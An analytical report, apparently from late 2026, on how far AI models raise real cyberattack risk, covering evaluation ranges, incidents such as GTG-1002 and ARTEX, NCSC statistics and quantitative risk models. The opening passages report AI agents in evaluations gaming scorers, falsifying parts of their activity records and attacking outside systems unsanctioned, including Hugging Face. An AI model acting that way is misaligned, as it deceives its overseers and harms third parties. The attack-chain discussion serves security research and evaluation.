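Another of the changes is hard to reconcile with realistic testing. AISI now checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, because it thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. But Zero Energy was valuable because its designers knew of no such route. Ranges like it are also the most likely to lead an agent to look for a way out, so evaluators who want such tests will have to isolate them especially well.

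The incidents also raise doubts about the scores. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. At OpenAI, agents worked out how to produce the secret strings for ExploitGym tasks without exploiting the programs. They held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the strings. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have passed by cheating. An evaluator who looked only at the final score could have mistaken this for hacking skill. Evaluators cannot always trust the activity records either, because the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those they examined.

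AISI now studies unsanctioned attacks in simulation, where they cannot harm outsiders. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

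## Attacks by criminals and states using AI

The agents in those accidents belonged to AI companies and government testers, who eventually disclosed what had happened. Criminals and spies don't publish incident reports, so outsiders depend on the companies whose models the attackers use, investigators who examine victims' machines, and agencies that count reported attacks. This evidence is patchier than test results, but it shows most directly whether attackers are using AI to do damage.

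### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations at once, including technology and financial companies, government bodies and critical infrastructure. Anthropic reported the campaign in November under the label GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, say that AI agents carried out 80–90% of the campaign with little human involvement.

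The percentage depends on whether one counts commands or important decisions. Suppose an agent issues 900 commands against a company, while a person chooses the target, approves the break-in and decides which files to steal. The AI did almost all the work measured by commands, but much less measured by the most important decisions. Either way, the campaign shows that attackers could hand over to AI most of the routine labour that had previously limited how many organisations a small team could attack at once.

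Anthropic said that only a small number of the attempts succeeded, but a spy who would be happy with secrets from any of thirty organisations can tolerate many failures. Claude also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Mittelsteadt and colleagues regard such inventions as a symptom of immature technology and think the problem is fading fast. They cite curl, whose maintainers were receiving more reports of genuine vulnerabilities by April 2026 than before AI, though the reports from Anthropic's scanner in November were much less reliable.

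Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic said it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. These steps may have helped the victims, but they did not let outsiders check the report's claims.

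The complaint is fair. Indicators could have confirmed that somebody broke into a particular company, but they would not have settled the main question of whether a person or a model chose each command. To check the 80–90% figure, an outsider would need the records of what the hackers asked Claude to do and what it did. Anthropic had those records because the hackers used a model running on its servers.

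Investigators can sometimes find evidence of AI in the malicious software itself. In 2025 Ukrainian authorities identified LameHug, malware linked to the Russian state group APT28. It used a language model to generate commands during the attack instead of carrying a fixed list. Anyone with a copy of the malware can see the request to the model in its code, so the use of AI is much easier to verify than in GTG-1002. But LameHug used the model for a narrow task, not to run a campaign.

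Two other cases suggest that attackers have since gone further. In February 2026 researchers discovered that someone had used OpenAI's GPT models together with Claude to break into Mexican government bodies and water utilities. When an attacker divides the work like this, neither developer sees all of it. According to ITPro, the security company CrowdStrike claims that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. But "support" could cover anything from drafting emails to running intrusions, and the group may have broken into far fewer organisations than it attacked.

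### The NCSC's annual figures

According to its Annual Review, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to 31 August 2026. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, meaning that they substantially affected national security, the economy or essential services.

Serious attacks appeared to have become much rarer. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025) gives the previous year's figures as 429 incidents handled, 204 of them nationally significant. Nationally significant incidents had therefore fallen by 61%, during a year in which AI models became much better at hacking.

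But the lower figure is hard to reconcile with what the agency said during the year. In April its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the UK was still handling four nationally significant incidents every week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, half a year would produce 104 incidents, more than the annual total of 80. The agency may have changed its definition, or Horne may have been repeating an old average. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the fall is poor evidence that the threat has receded.

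Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) reports that the NCSC dealt with 200 incidents affecting UK critical infrastructure between June 2025 and May 2026, three quarters of which came from states or were linked to hostile states.

The review's most quoted figure is that 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four familiar routes, such as phishing or misuse of valid accounts. Sceptics can point out that attackers still rely on methods defenders have known about for decades. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association, adds that no AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. Even state-linked intruders often used flaws that already had a patch.

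People who are more worried can answer that an AI agent can work through all four routes cheaply. Suppose a gang has enough staff to try 100 companies a month and gets into five. If agents let it try 1,000 equally vulnerable companies, it gets into 50. The number of victims grows tenfold, while the share of incidents that began with phishing or a stolen password stays the same.

Both readings are possible because the figure describes how intruders got in, and it would be 88% whether AI had carried out all of those attacks or none of them. Intruders who used a familiar route may also have exploited a new flaw, since a break-in through a public website with a previously unknown vulnerability would also count towards the 88%. The figure is good evidence about which defences to strengthen first, but almost no evidence about how much AI has changed the threat.

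### What the NCSC expects by 2028

Alongside the review, the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment of AI-enabled intrusion up to 2028. It draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, so outsiders can't check all of its reasoning.

UK intelligence analysts attach rough probabilities to certain phrases. "Likely" means about 55–75%, "highly likely" about 80–90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more. Summaries of the NCSC's work don't always preserve these distinctions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) says the agency thinks AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028, while techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* says such malware will "likely" be used. The headline of the agency's own press release says the UK is facing AI-powered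 attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, without giving a probability.

In June the NCSC had also said that attackers were highly likely to use AI by 2028 against known vulnerabilities in the old technology that runs UK infrastructure. It thinks China probably intends to use AI against critical services and is the state best placed to do so. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is highly likely to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

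These forecasts are less dramatic than they may sound. A single ransomware attack that used AI-powered malware would make the first one true, even if it did no more damage than an ordinary attack. The forecasts also don't cover how many attacks would succeed or what they would cost. Those numbers would be more useful to a company deciding how much to spend on security than knowing whether AI will be used in at least one attack.

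The agency had been more confident in May 2025, when it assessed that AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities by 2027, according to NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*. The attacks of autumn 2026 look like the automation it expected, though they mostly exploited weaknesses even simpler than known vulnerabilities.

### The tools attackers used in autumn 2026

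The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November involved "agentic offensive frameworks". Such a framework connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so that the model can plan a step, carry it out, examine the result and adapt. It does much the same job as the scaffolds that evaluators use. Developers originally built these frameworks for penetration testing, and some are free to download.

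The best known is ARTEX, a Chinese tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) describes it as a control platform that communicates with several AI agents and works with different language models. Its original online repository disappeared in October after reports of misuse, but copies remain available. The FBI says attackers have used it since at least August. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Firms Turn Down Work As Breeches Jump 100%* (2026) reports that in some of the intrusions the FBI linked to ARTEX, attackers gained privileged access to company networks in under three hours. The FBI also identified attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves stole the data of about 67,000 customers.

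GPT-6.2 Astra is probably a much better hacker than the models most criminals use, yet its fastest takeover of Zero Energy still took just over five hours. The ARTEX victims were presumably much easier targets. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, says the tools look for systems reachable from the internet and then rapidly try lists of weak passwords. They also abuse API endpoints, the addresses through which programs request data from one another. According to the NCSC, these attacks did not rely on new memory-corruption bugs, or even on known flaws that victims had failed to patch.

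The autumn attacks therefore did not need the skills that had alarmed people in April. A model can try weak passwords on thousands of servers without being able to build a browser exploit. The skills measured by exploit benchmarks did not cause this rise in attacks, so it is not evidence that high scores predict real attacks. It also cannot be used to predict what criminals will do once they can afford models that are good at building exploits.

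The NCSC said the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals didn't already have, but that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An attacker who would have given up after an evening can now leave an agent running for a week. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) adds that attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or buy access to other models from illegal resellers. When a criminal runs an open model on his own machine, no one keeps records that outsiders could examine, so such campaigns may never be described in a report like Anthropic's.

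### The attacks on three governments

Within two weeks in November, the European Commission, the Canadian government and the British prime minister each said that attackers had used AI against public bodies. The three made their claims with different degrees of certainty:

| Target | What officials said about AI | Tool identified | Known effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | "done with AI tools" | ARTEX, according to an unnamed EU official | Staff applications offline |
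| Canadian government | Attackers appeared to use AI-enabled tools | None | Export-permit system breached, other services disrupted |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack | None | Several services offline |

The Commission detected the attack on its systems on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, but said nothing publicly until Politico reported it on 19 November. The attack disrupted internal applications for about ten days, including one staff system for salaries and leave and another for medical expenses. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes the spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that an investigation had confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" which used a publicly available tool. He did not name the tool or the attackers. He knew of no ransom demand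 and said there was no evidence so far of a breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which does not rule out a breach affecting some of them.

The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* reports that an EU official told Politico the tool was ARTEX, and that CERT-EU, the security agency for EU institutions, had identified it. CERT-EU had warned about ARTEX two weeks before the attack became public. It said it had seen similar activity, highly likely involving ARTEX, against the bodies it protects. This makes the Commission's case the best supported of the three, although the identification of ARTEX in this attack rests on an anonymous source.

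Regnier's remarks also hint at the stage at which the attackers used AI. Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) quotes him as saying that such tools can be "misused to detect vulnerabilities", just before he confirmed their use in this case. The attackers may have used AI mainly to search for a way in. They may also have let it run the whole intrusion, which ARTEX is designed to help with, but the Commission's public statements don't establish that.

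Canada announced on 30 November that it had detected unauthorised activity on government networks over several weeks. Officials said this "appears to be the result of" attackers using AI-enabled tools, according to AFP's *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026). The foreign ministry had discovered on 25 November a breach of the system companies use to apply for export permits, including permits for military goods. According to Juno News' *Canadian government besieged by a barrage of cyberattacks*, the defence minister confirmed that the attack had also affected his department, including a military recruitment website, and declined to say whether a state was responsible.

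Canada's cyber agency said that attackers increasingly use AI to connect several stages of an attack and repeat them across many targets, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). In the quoted remarks, the agency described a general trend and did not specify which stages the attackers automated in the Canadian case.

The evidence is thinnest for the British department, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the department detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November. The department's statement that Saturday described an attempt to gain unauthorised access, and the article mentions no claim that AI was involved. On Monday the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools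 appeared to have enabled the attack. The government did not name the tools or methods, and IBTimes UK warned readers not to mistake the government's assessment for a completed forensic finding.

Investigators may well have learned something over the weekend that they could not publish. But Burnham used the attack to argue for international controls on AI, and any government would find it less embarrassing to blame a powerful new technology than an old password. Although he may be right, his statement should carry less weight than a technical report, for the same reason that sceptics gave less weight to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview than to AISI's tests.

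Some news reports dropped the governments' qualifications. The Jakarta Post (2026) wrote that all three had suffered "separate AI-assisted cyberattacks". Others described a single spree against allied countries, though Canada's statement drew no link to the European or British attacks. Attacks by different groups could look alike if the groups all used ARTEX or something similar.

AI activity on a government network may not come from a criminal or a spy. In late September, Canada's cyber agency responded to reports of suspected AI agents on public government websites and said it had found no sign of a compromise, according to Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system*. Two months earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face by themselves. An investigator who finds traces of an AI agent therefore has to work out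 whether anyone ordered the attack.

### More reports in November than in the previous six months

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* states that people reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. If so, the November figure was more than six times the monthly average for May to October. The article gives no counts, so the scale is unclear. The statement would be true if there were seven reports in November after six in the previous six months, or 700 after 600.

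Even large counts would not show that attacks had increased by the same factor. The NCSC received about 150 reports of all kinds a month in the year to August. Suppose the monthly number stayed the same, and victims blamed AI in 2% of cases from May to October and in 15% of cases in November. The agency would then have recorded 18 AI-assisted attacks in six months and about 22 in November, even though the total number of attacks per month had not changed.

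Victims had several reasons to start blaming AI in November. CERT-EU issued its warning about ARTEX at the beginning of the month, the FBI followed on the 13th, and the Commission confirmed on the 19th that it had been attacked. The NCSC also published guidance on agentic frameworks. A company that had recorded thousands of failed logins as an ordinary nuisance in August might have reported the same thing as an AI attack in November. Publicity can also help security teams find real attacks, because they now know what to search for.

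The statement is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI-assisted attacks are growing. Other sources give better evidence that something changed in the autumn, because they count breaches whether or not anyone attributes them to AI.

### Incident-response figures for October

When a company discovers an intrusion, it often hires specialists to remove the intruder and find out what happened. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, which some in the industry call "Black October". Most reported large increases, many of them between 30% and 100%. The comparisons below come from The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026):

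| Firm | October 2026 figure |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers for response teams |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as in October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice its average monthly incidents in 2026 |
| Kroll | 72% more incidents than in October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | 60% more |
| Rapid7 | 41% more, but no rise in severe incidents |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more |
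| Sophos and Huntress | No change in incidents |

The figures are not directly comparable, because some firms counted calls for help and others counted confirmed incidents. Counting calls may exaggerate the rise, because a victim that one firm turns away will call another, so several firms may count the same attack. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year. Chance could explain some of the smaller increases, since a firm that usually handles 50 cases a month will occasionally handle 63, a rise of about a quarter. But it is very unlikely to explain why so many firms saw large increases in the same month.

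Most of these firms also sell protection against the threat they describe. Sophos and Huntress had the same commercial reason to report a surge and didn't, which makes the whole survey more believable. Sophos did say its billable hours had risen by 23%, so its cases may be taking longer.

Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. His firm's cases had climbed all year, but the growth was in lower-level intrusions. If ten of every hundred cases used to be severe, a 41% rise with no additional severe cases would mean ten in 141. One would expect this pattern if AI mostly let attackers try simple methods in more places. The pattern would be less reassuring if attackers plan to use many of the minor intrusions as footholds later.

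None of these figures isolates the effect of AI on attackers. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline and Canada began urgent patching after researchers used AI to find long-hidden vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. A serious flaw in such common software could increase break-ins even if no attacker used AI. AI would still have contributed by helping researchers find the flaw, whereas most headlines described attackers using AI.

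The rise is more striking because some earlier measures had barely moved. ITPro's *Depressingly familiar* (2026) reports that 43% of British businesses experienced a breach or attack in the government's 2025/26 survey, about the same as the year before. The share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. Most of the attacks in the survey are phishing, and a business counts once whether it receives one phishing email or a thousand, so the 43% figure would hardly change if attacks multiplied. The ransomware figure is more informative, and suggests that damage from AI-assisted ransomware was not widespread among British businesses before the autumn.

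### How quickly attackers use a flaw

One of the clearest predictions from the alarmed experts is that AI will shorten the time between a flaw's publication and its first use by attackers. The NCSC said in May 2025 that this time had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. Testing the prediction would require measuring the delay in the same way before and after capable models became available. The speed of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench suggests that the delay could shrink a great deal, but does not show that criminals have become as fast.

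Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites Verizon's annual breach report, in which attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Exploitation had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in. Faster exploit writing could explain the increase, but so could better login methods that made stolen passwords less useful. Because the figure is a share of all breaches, it doesn't show how many attacks there were.

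Intruders also seem to act faster once inside. BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* (2026) cites a report by the insurer QBE that attackers can now go from initial access to exploitation within 30 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes in 2021. Much of that speedup may have come before AI agents could hack. In a more recent comparison, Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest quarter of attackers in 2025 copied data out four times as fast as the fastest quarter in 2024. This fits the claim that automation leaves defenders less time, though ordinary scripts can also copy files quickly.

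### Why it is hard to tell whether attackers used AI

Governments, companies and journalists have no agreed definition of an AI-assisted attack. The term could cover both a gang that asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a phishing email and one that tells an agent to break into a hundred companies unsupervised. If an agency counts both, its total may grow just because more people are using chatbots. Regnier called the attack on the Commission "AI generated" and also said that attackers had misused "AI-assisted" tools, two terms that could describe very different amounts of automation.

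Even with a clear definition, victims rarely see the attacker's tools. A company's logs may show that someone tried 4,000 passwords, logged in at 3.12 a.m. and opened a database, but not who or what chose those steps. A fast, regular pace suggests a machine, but criminals have used automated scripts for decades. Recognizing the software can be a better clue, and is how CERT-EU could connect activity with ARTEX. However, attackers can modify a public tool to hide it, and finding the tool doesn't show how many of the decisions the AI model made.

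Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that almost nothing is known about the traces AI agents leave, and that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the threat. They expect agents to vary their behaviour more than conventional malware does, so a pattern that identifies one attack may not identify the next. They recommend decoy systems that attract autonomous attackers and record what they do. Decoys could detect some attacks that nobody would otherwise report, but mostly those by agents that search widely, because a spy who already knows his target has no reason to visit a decoy.

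Many attacks never enter the statistics. Spies who copy documents want to avoid discovery, and the most capable attackers are probably the least likely to be counted. Some victims also keep quiet. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity leaders underreport cyber incidents to executives* (2025) reports that nearly half of the security leaders who responded to a 2025 survey by the security company VikingCloud admitted that they had not told their executives or board about material breaches. Most respondents suspected that attackers had used AI against them in the previous year, which is weaker evidence than a forensic finding.

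Britain plans to require essential services and some of their suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That should eventually make the figures more complete, but the number of reports will probably jump when the law takes effect, even if attacks don't increase. Official counts include some attacks only loosely described as "AI-assisted" and omit attacks that nobody discovered or reported, so the present figures could be too high or too low.

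## Going from test results to real-world risk

Counts of AI-assisted attacks are too unreliable to show how much danger a company is in. The alternative is to start from what AI models can do in tests and work out what else has to happen before anyone suffers a loss. An attacker must want to act, and must either get a capable model past its safeguards or find one that has none. He must also gain access to a network and complete the attack before defenders stop him, and the attack must cause harm.

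Tests cover these links unevenly. AISI's ranges show whether a model can complete an attack when nobody tries to stop it, and jailbreak tests give some idea of how well safeguards hold. Neither kind of test shows how many criminals would attempt an attack, or how much a stolen password hash would cost its owner.

Harm is especially hard to infer from a successful break-in. Spies can read a ministry's email for years without changing what its government does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) reviews why publicly known cyber operations have largely had less strategic effect than expected. Sulmeyer thinks a shortage of expert staff has limited such operations more than anything else, and that AI will matter mainly by easing that shortage.

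### How published risk models estimate the steps

Some researchers have tried to put numbers on the whole chain. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine risk models built by the non-profit SaferAI, which range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each one multiplies four quantities:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

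To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split an attack into the goals in MITRE's catalogue and assume that the attacker must achieve all the essential ones. Their most detailed example is a gang of about ten people who break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees, steal data and encrypt files for ransom. These are their central estimates for a gang without AI:

| Step | Chance of success |
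|---|---|
| Getting in through an internet-facing system | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Exploring the network | 85% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting valuable data | 90% |
| Keeping control of the compromised machines | 90% |
| Copying the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% |

Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps did, so multiplying them gives the chance of getting through all of them. The gang encrypts files in about 6.4% of attempts and receives a ransom in about 1.9%. Murray and colleagues estimate that ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year. That gives 2,000 attempts a year, of which about 128 encrypt files and about 38 bring in a ransom. Their simulation draws from a range of values for each step, so its averages differ from these figures.

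The example also shows two ways AI could increase harm. It could make the gangs more likely to succeed at each step before payment, which would increase successful attacks at most about sixteenfold, because no probability can exceed 100%. It could also increase the number of gangs and attempts, which has no such limit.

Murray and colleagues took their figures for attacks without AI from incident data, case studies and vendors' reports, and had an expert review each risk model. Many of the figures still involve guesswork. To arrive at ten gangs, the researchers started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its developers, a total they estimated partly from what is known about one large operation, LockBit. They then multiplied this total by four fractions, such as the share of groups that attack businesses of this size. They think the true number of gangs could be from one to 40.

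They settled on 200 attempts a year after three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400. The two higher results assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. If the real rate is 5%, the gangs must be making twice as many attempts to achieve the successes on record, so the estimated number of victims hardly changes. But AI could then raise the gangs' success rate up to twentyfold, rather than tenfold.

Estimating the effect of AI takes still more judgement. The researchers showed experts hacking puzzles from Cybench and tasks from BountyBench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities. For each task, the experts estimated how every factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve it. They then discussed and revised their answers. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they assessed only the small-business ransomware scenario.

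For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, reproduces the instructions given to the model, including the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident." On the one scenario both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

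With the best AI of October 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, top-level espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect the falls are partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often left out the rare, very costly outcomes that had raised the average in the estimates without AI. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

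The risk models are also incomplete. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), set out a six-step scenario of attacks on large corporations but estimated only one step, developing and deploying malware.

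Better data on real attacks would help more than more estimates. For their list of attack types, Murray and colleagues drew on work by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had studied incident data from Google's own security teams on real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Few outsiders can see such data. For now, such risk models are mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Two experts who argue about the risk may find that they agree on how skilled the AI is, but that their estimates of how many criminals will use it differ tenfold.

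### How detection adds up over a long attack

To see what defenders contribute, imagine an attacker who never makes a mistake and fails only if someone catches him. His attack has 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and each step has the same independent chance of being detected and stopped.

| Chance of being stopped at each step | Attacks completed | Compromises among 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 524 |
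| 5% | 19% | 194 |
| 10% | 3.4% | 34 |

Both sides of the dispute can draw on the last row. A company whose security team stops 10% of steps has a 97% chance of defeating a given attack, which supports practitioners who say that a defended network is very different from a test range. But an attacker who can easily try a thousand such companies still gets into about 34 of them.

The calculation is wrong in several ways, some of which make its estimate too high and others too low. One error is that it treats all companies as equally likely to stop an attack. Suppose nobody is watching at 500 of the firms, while the other 500 stop 20% of steps. The average is still 10%, but the attacker now compromises about 500 firms instead of 34, because he takes over all the unwatched firms and almost none of the others. Peter Haigh of the NCSC seems to see British companies in roughly this way.

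The steps of a single attack also differ in how likely defenders are to notice them. Reading a file on a compromised laptop may leave no trace that anyone checks, while creating a new administrator account often triggers an alert. If only eight of the 32 steps are visible to defenders, and each of those has a 10% chance of being stopped, the attacker finishes 43% of the time. But an analyst who notices one odd login will look harder at whatever happens next, which makes every later step riskier for the intruder.

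An alert stops an attack only if someone acts on it. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study in which analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or about two to 13 a day, were linked to real attacks.

Earlier attacks can also make later ones harder. Prinos and Brush of Horizon3.ai used the company's automated attack tool against an eight-machine network protected by a commercial Microsoft product. At first they left old alerts in place between attacks. The product began treating the machines as high-risk. It restricted user accounts, isolated machines and stopped the tool's later attacks so early that several runs in a row produced almost no data. The researchers had to clear the alerts so that each attempt started fresh, which a criminal returning to the same company cannot do.

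A security vendor that detects an attack on one customer can warn the others. If an attacker works through 1,000 companies one at a time, and the first detection blocks him everywhere, he has only a 3.4% chance of compromising any of them. If he attacks them all at once, the warning comes too late and he still compromises 34. In practice, vendors need time to spread a warning and attackers can change their tools, so the result would fall between these two cases. Attackers therefore have good reason to hit many targets at once, as the GTG-1002 group did.

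The AI model's provider may also notice the attacks. If it has a 1% chance of spotting each one and then closes the attacker's account, the attacker makes about 100 attacks on average, which yield three or four compromises. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machines avoids this check. The check also depends on how quickly the provider detects an attack, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face.

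Finally, an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had a 3.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty times on one company would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the defenders learned nothing from the failed attempts.

### What a pass or a failure shows

A failure on an easy test can be much more informative than a pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could take over a defended network. Suppose also that a model with this ability would pass a test on an undefended range 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. A pass should then raise the evaluator's estimate only to 28%, while a failure should lower it to 3%.

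This holds only if the evaluators gave the model a proper chance. With a small token budget, the stronger kind of model might pass only 50% of the time and the weaker kind 30%. A failure would then lower the estimate only to 15%. Poor scaffolds and refusals weaken the evidence from a failure in the same way.

For a model's failure to show that a real target is safe, the test must also be easier than that target in every way that matters. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it took part in the attack on Hugging Face and exploited a flaw in another organisation's live website. Those targets had exposed login credentials or a basic vulnerability, weaknesses that Zero Energy's designers had tried to exclude. A model's failure on a hardened range therefore does not show that ordinary companies are safe from it.

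Tests by the firm Irregular show that a model's success in a test without defenders may be a poor guide to how well it avoids detection. GPT-6 Astra's average success in simulated network attacks was 100%, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. Those skills help a model succeed when there are no defenders, but its score on tests of evasion was almost the same as Sol's, at 52% compared with 51%.

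Irregular also found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". However, Astra solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, in every completed run. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", or may have given the model different budgets. Until evaluators describe such targets in a common way, comparing the actual controls is more useful than relying on the label.

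### Where ranges are easier and where they are harder

Practitioners tend to list the ways in which a range is easier than a real network, and people worried about AI tend to list the ways in which it is harder. Both lists are accurate:

| Easier for the attacker in a range | Harder for the attacker in a range |
|---|---|
| Nobody investigates alerts or disconnects machines | No employees to deceive with phishing |
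| Failed attempts have no consequences | Few forgotten servers or leaked passwords |
| The attacker may start inside the network | Often no internet access for looking up exploits or fetching tools |
| The designers may have planted a route | No human hacker to help when the model gets stuck |
| Security products may lack their vendor's online services | A fixed budget for each attempt |
| Evaluators switch off the model's safeguards | One assigned target, with no option to choose a weaker one |

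Not every feature appears in every range. Zero Energy had no planted route, and AISI gave agents internet access in the July exercise that went wrong. Network size and cloud services could each make an attack easier or harder.

How much each entry matters depends on the company, so counting the entries would not settle anything. The most reassuring entry on the left does not apply to a small supplier without a security team, but most of the entries on the right still do, so a range may well understate the danger to that company. Both columns matter for the security manager from the first example.

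Being able to choose a target matters most to a ransomware gang, which does not care which company pays. Even if the average company were as hard to break into as Zero Energy, the gang would attack the weakest companies it could find. A spy who wants one firm's designs has to get past that firm's defences, so a result on a well-designed cyber range is a better guide to the spy's chances than to the gang's.

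Security products may make less difference than either column suggests. Prinos and Brush cite an assessment of eleven commercial endpoint products, which found that most neither blocked nor logged the majority of attacks. They also cite a comparison of three vendors' detection rules, which covered only about half the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. In their own laboratory, however, the automatic response in Microsoft's product stopped whole attack runs. A product's effect apparently depends heavily on how a company sets it up and on what the product has already detected.

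A defence that works on one network may also fail on another. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) replayed the same five-stage ransomware attack in three formats that security tools use for their records. Two simple detection programs spotted all five stages in every format, but in one format, one of the programs could identify the process responsible in only three stages. Its users would have had trouble working out what to shut down. The experiment concerned defence software, but evaluators have the same reason to test an attacking model on several networks before they generalise.

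### The record of predictions

Past forecasts offer another way to judge the two sides. Many of the best-known statements are too vague to score, but some are specific enough:

| Prediction | Source | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy | AISI | Wrong |
| Models would advance substantially within months | Anthropic, April | Right, judging by test results |
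| Mythos Preview would do worse on industrial controls unless the attacker supplied expertise | Schneier and Lie, April | Doubtful since it completed Cooling Tower |
| AI-enabled attacks would probably grow | Dave Chismon of the NCSC, September | Right, according to the NCSC |
| Open-weight models will match Astra's hacking ability during 2027 | Peter Haigh of the NCSC | Still open |
| If Mythos became widely available, every criminal could hack any major infrastructure | Thomas Friedman, April | Anthropic has restricted the original model, so nobody has tested this |

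AISI's failed forecast is the most instructive, because the institute had better access to models than almost anyone and had designed the test itself. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. The mistake is partly excusable because the router error made the task easier than AISI intended. AISI would have to test the same models again to learn whether the intended version would have lasted until January.

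The miss was also part of a pattern. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports AISI as saying that progress in 2026 had been faster than it forecast, even though it kept revising its forecasts upwards. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded its revised trend for the time horizon. Because AISI's forecasts have repeatedly been too low, its next one should be adjusted upwards.

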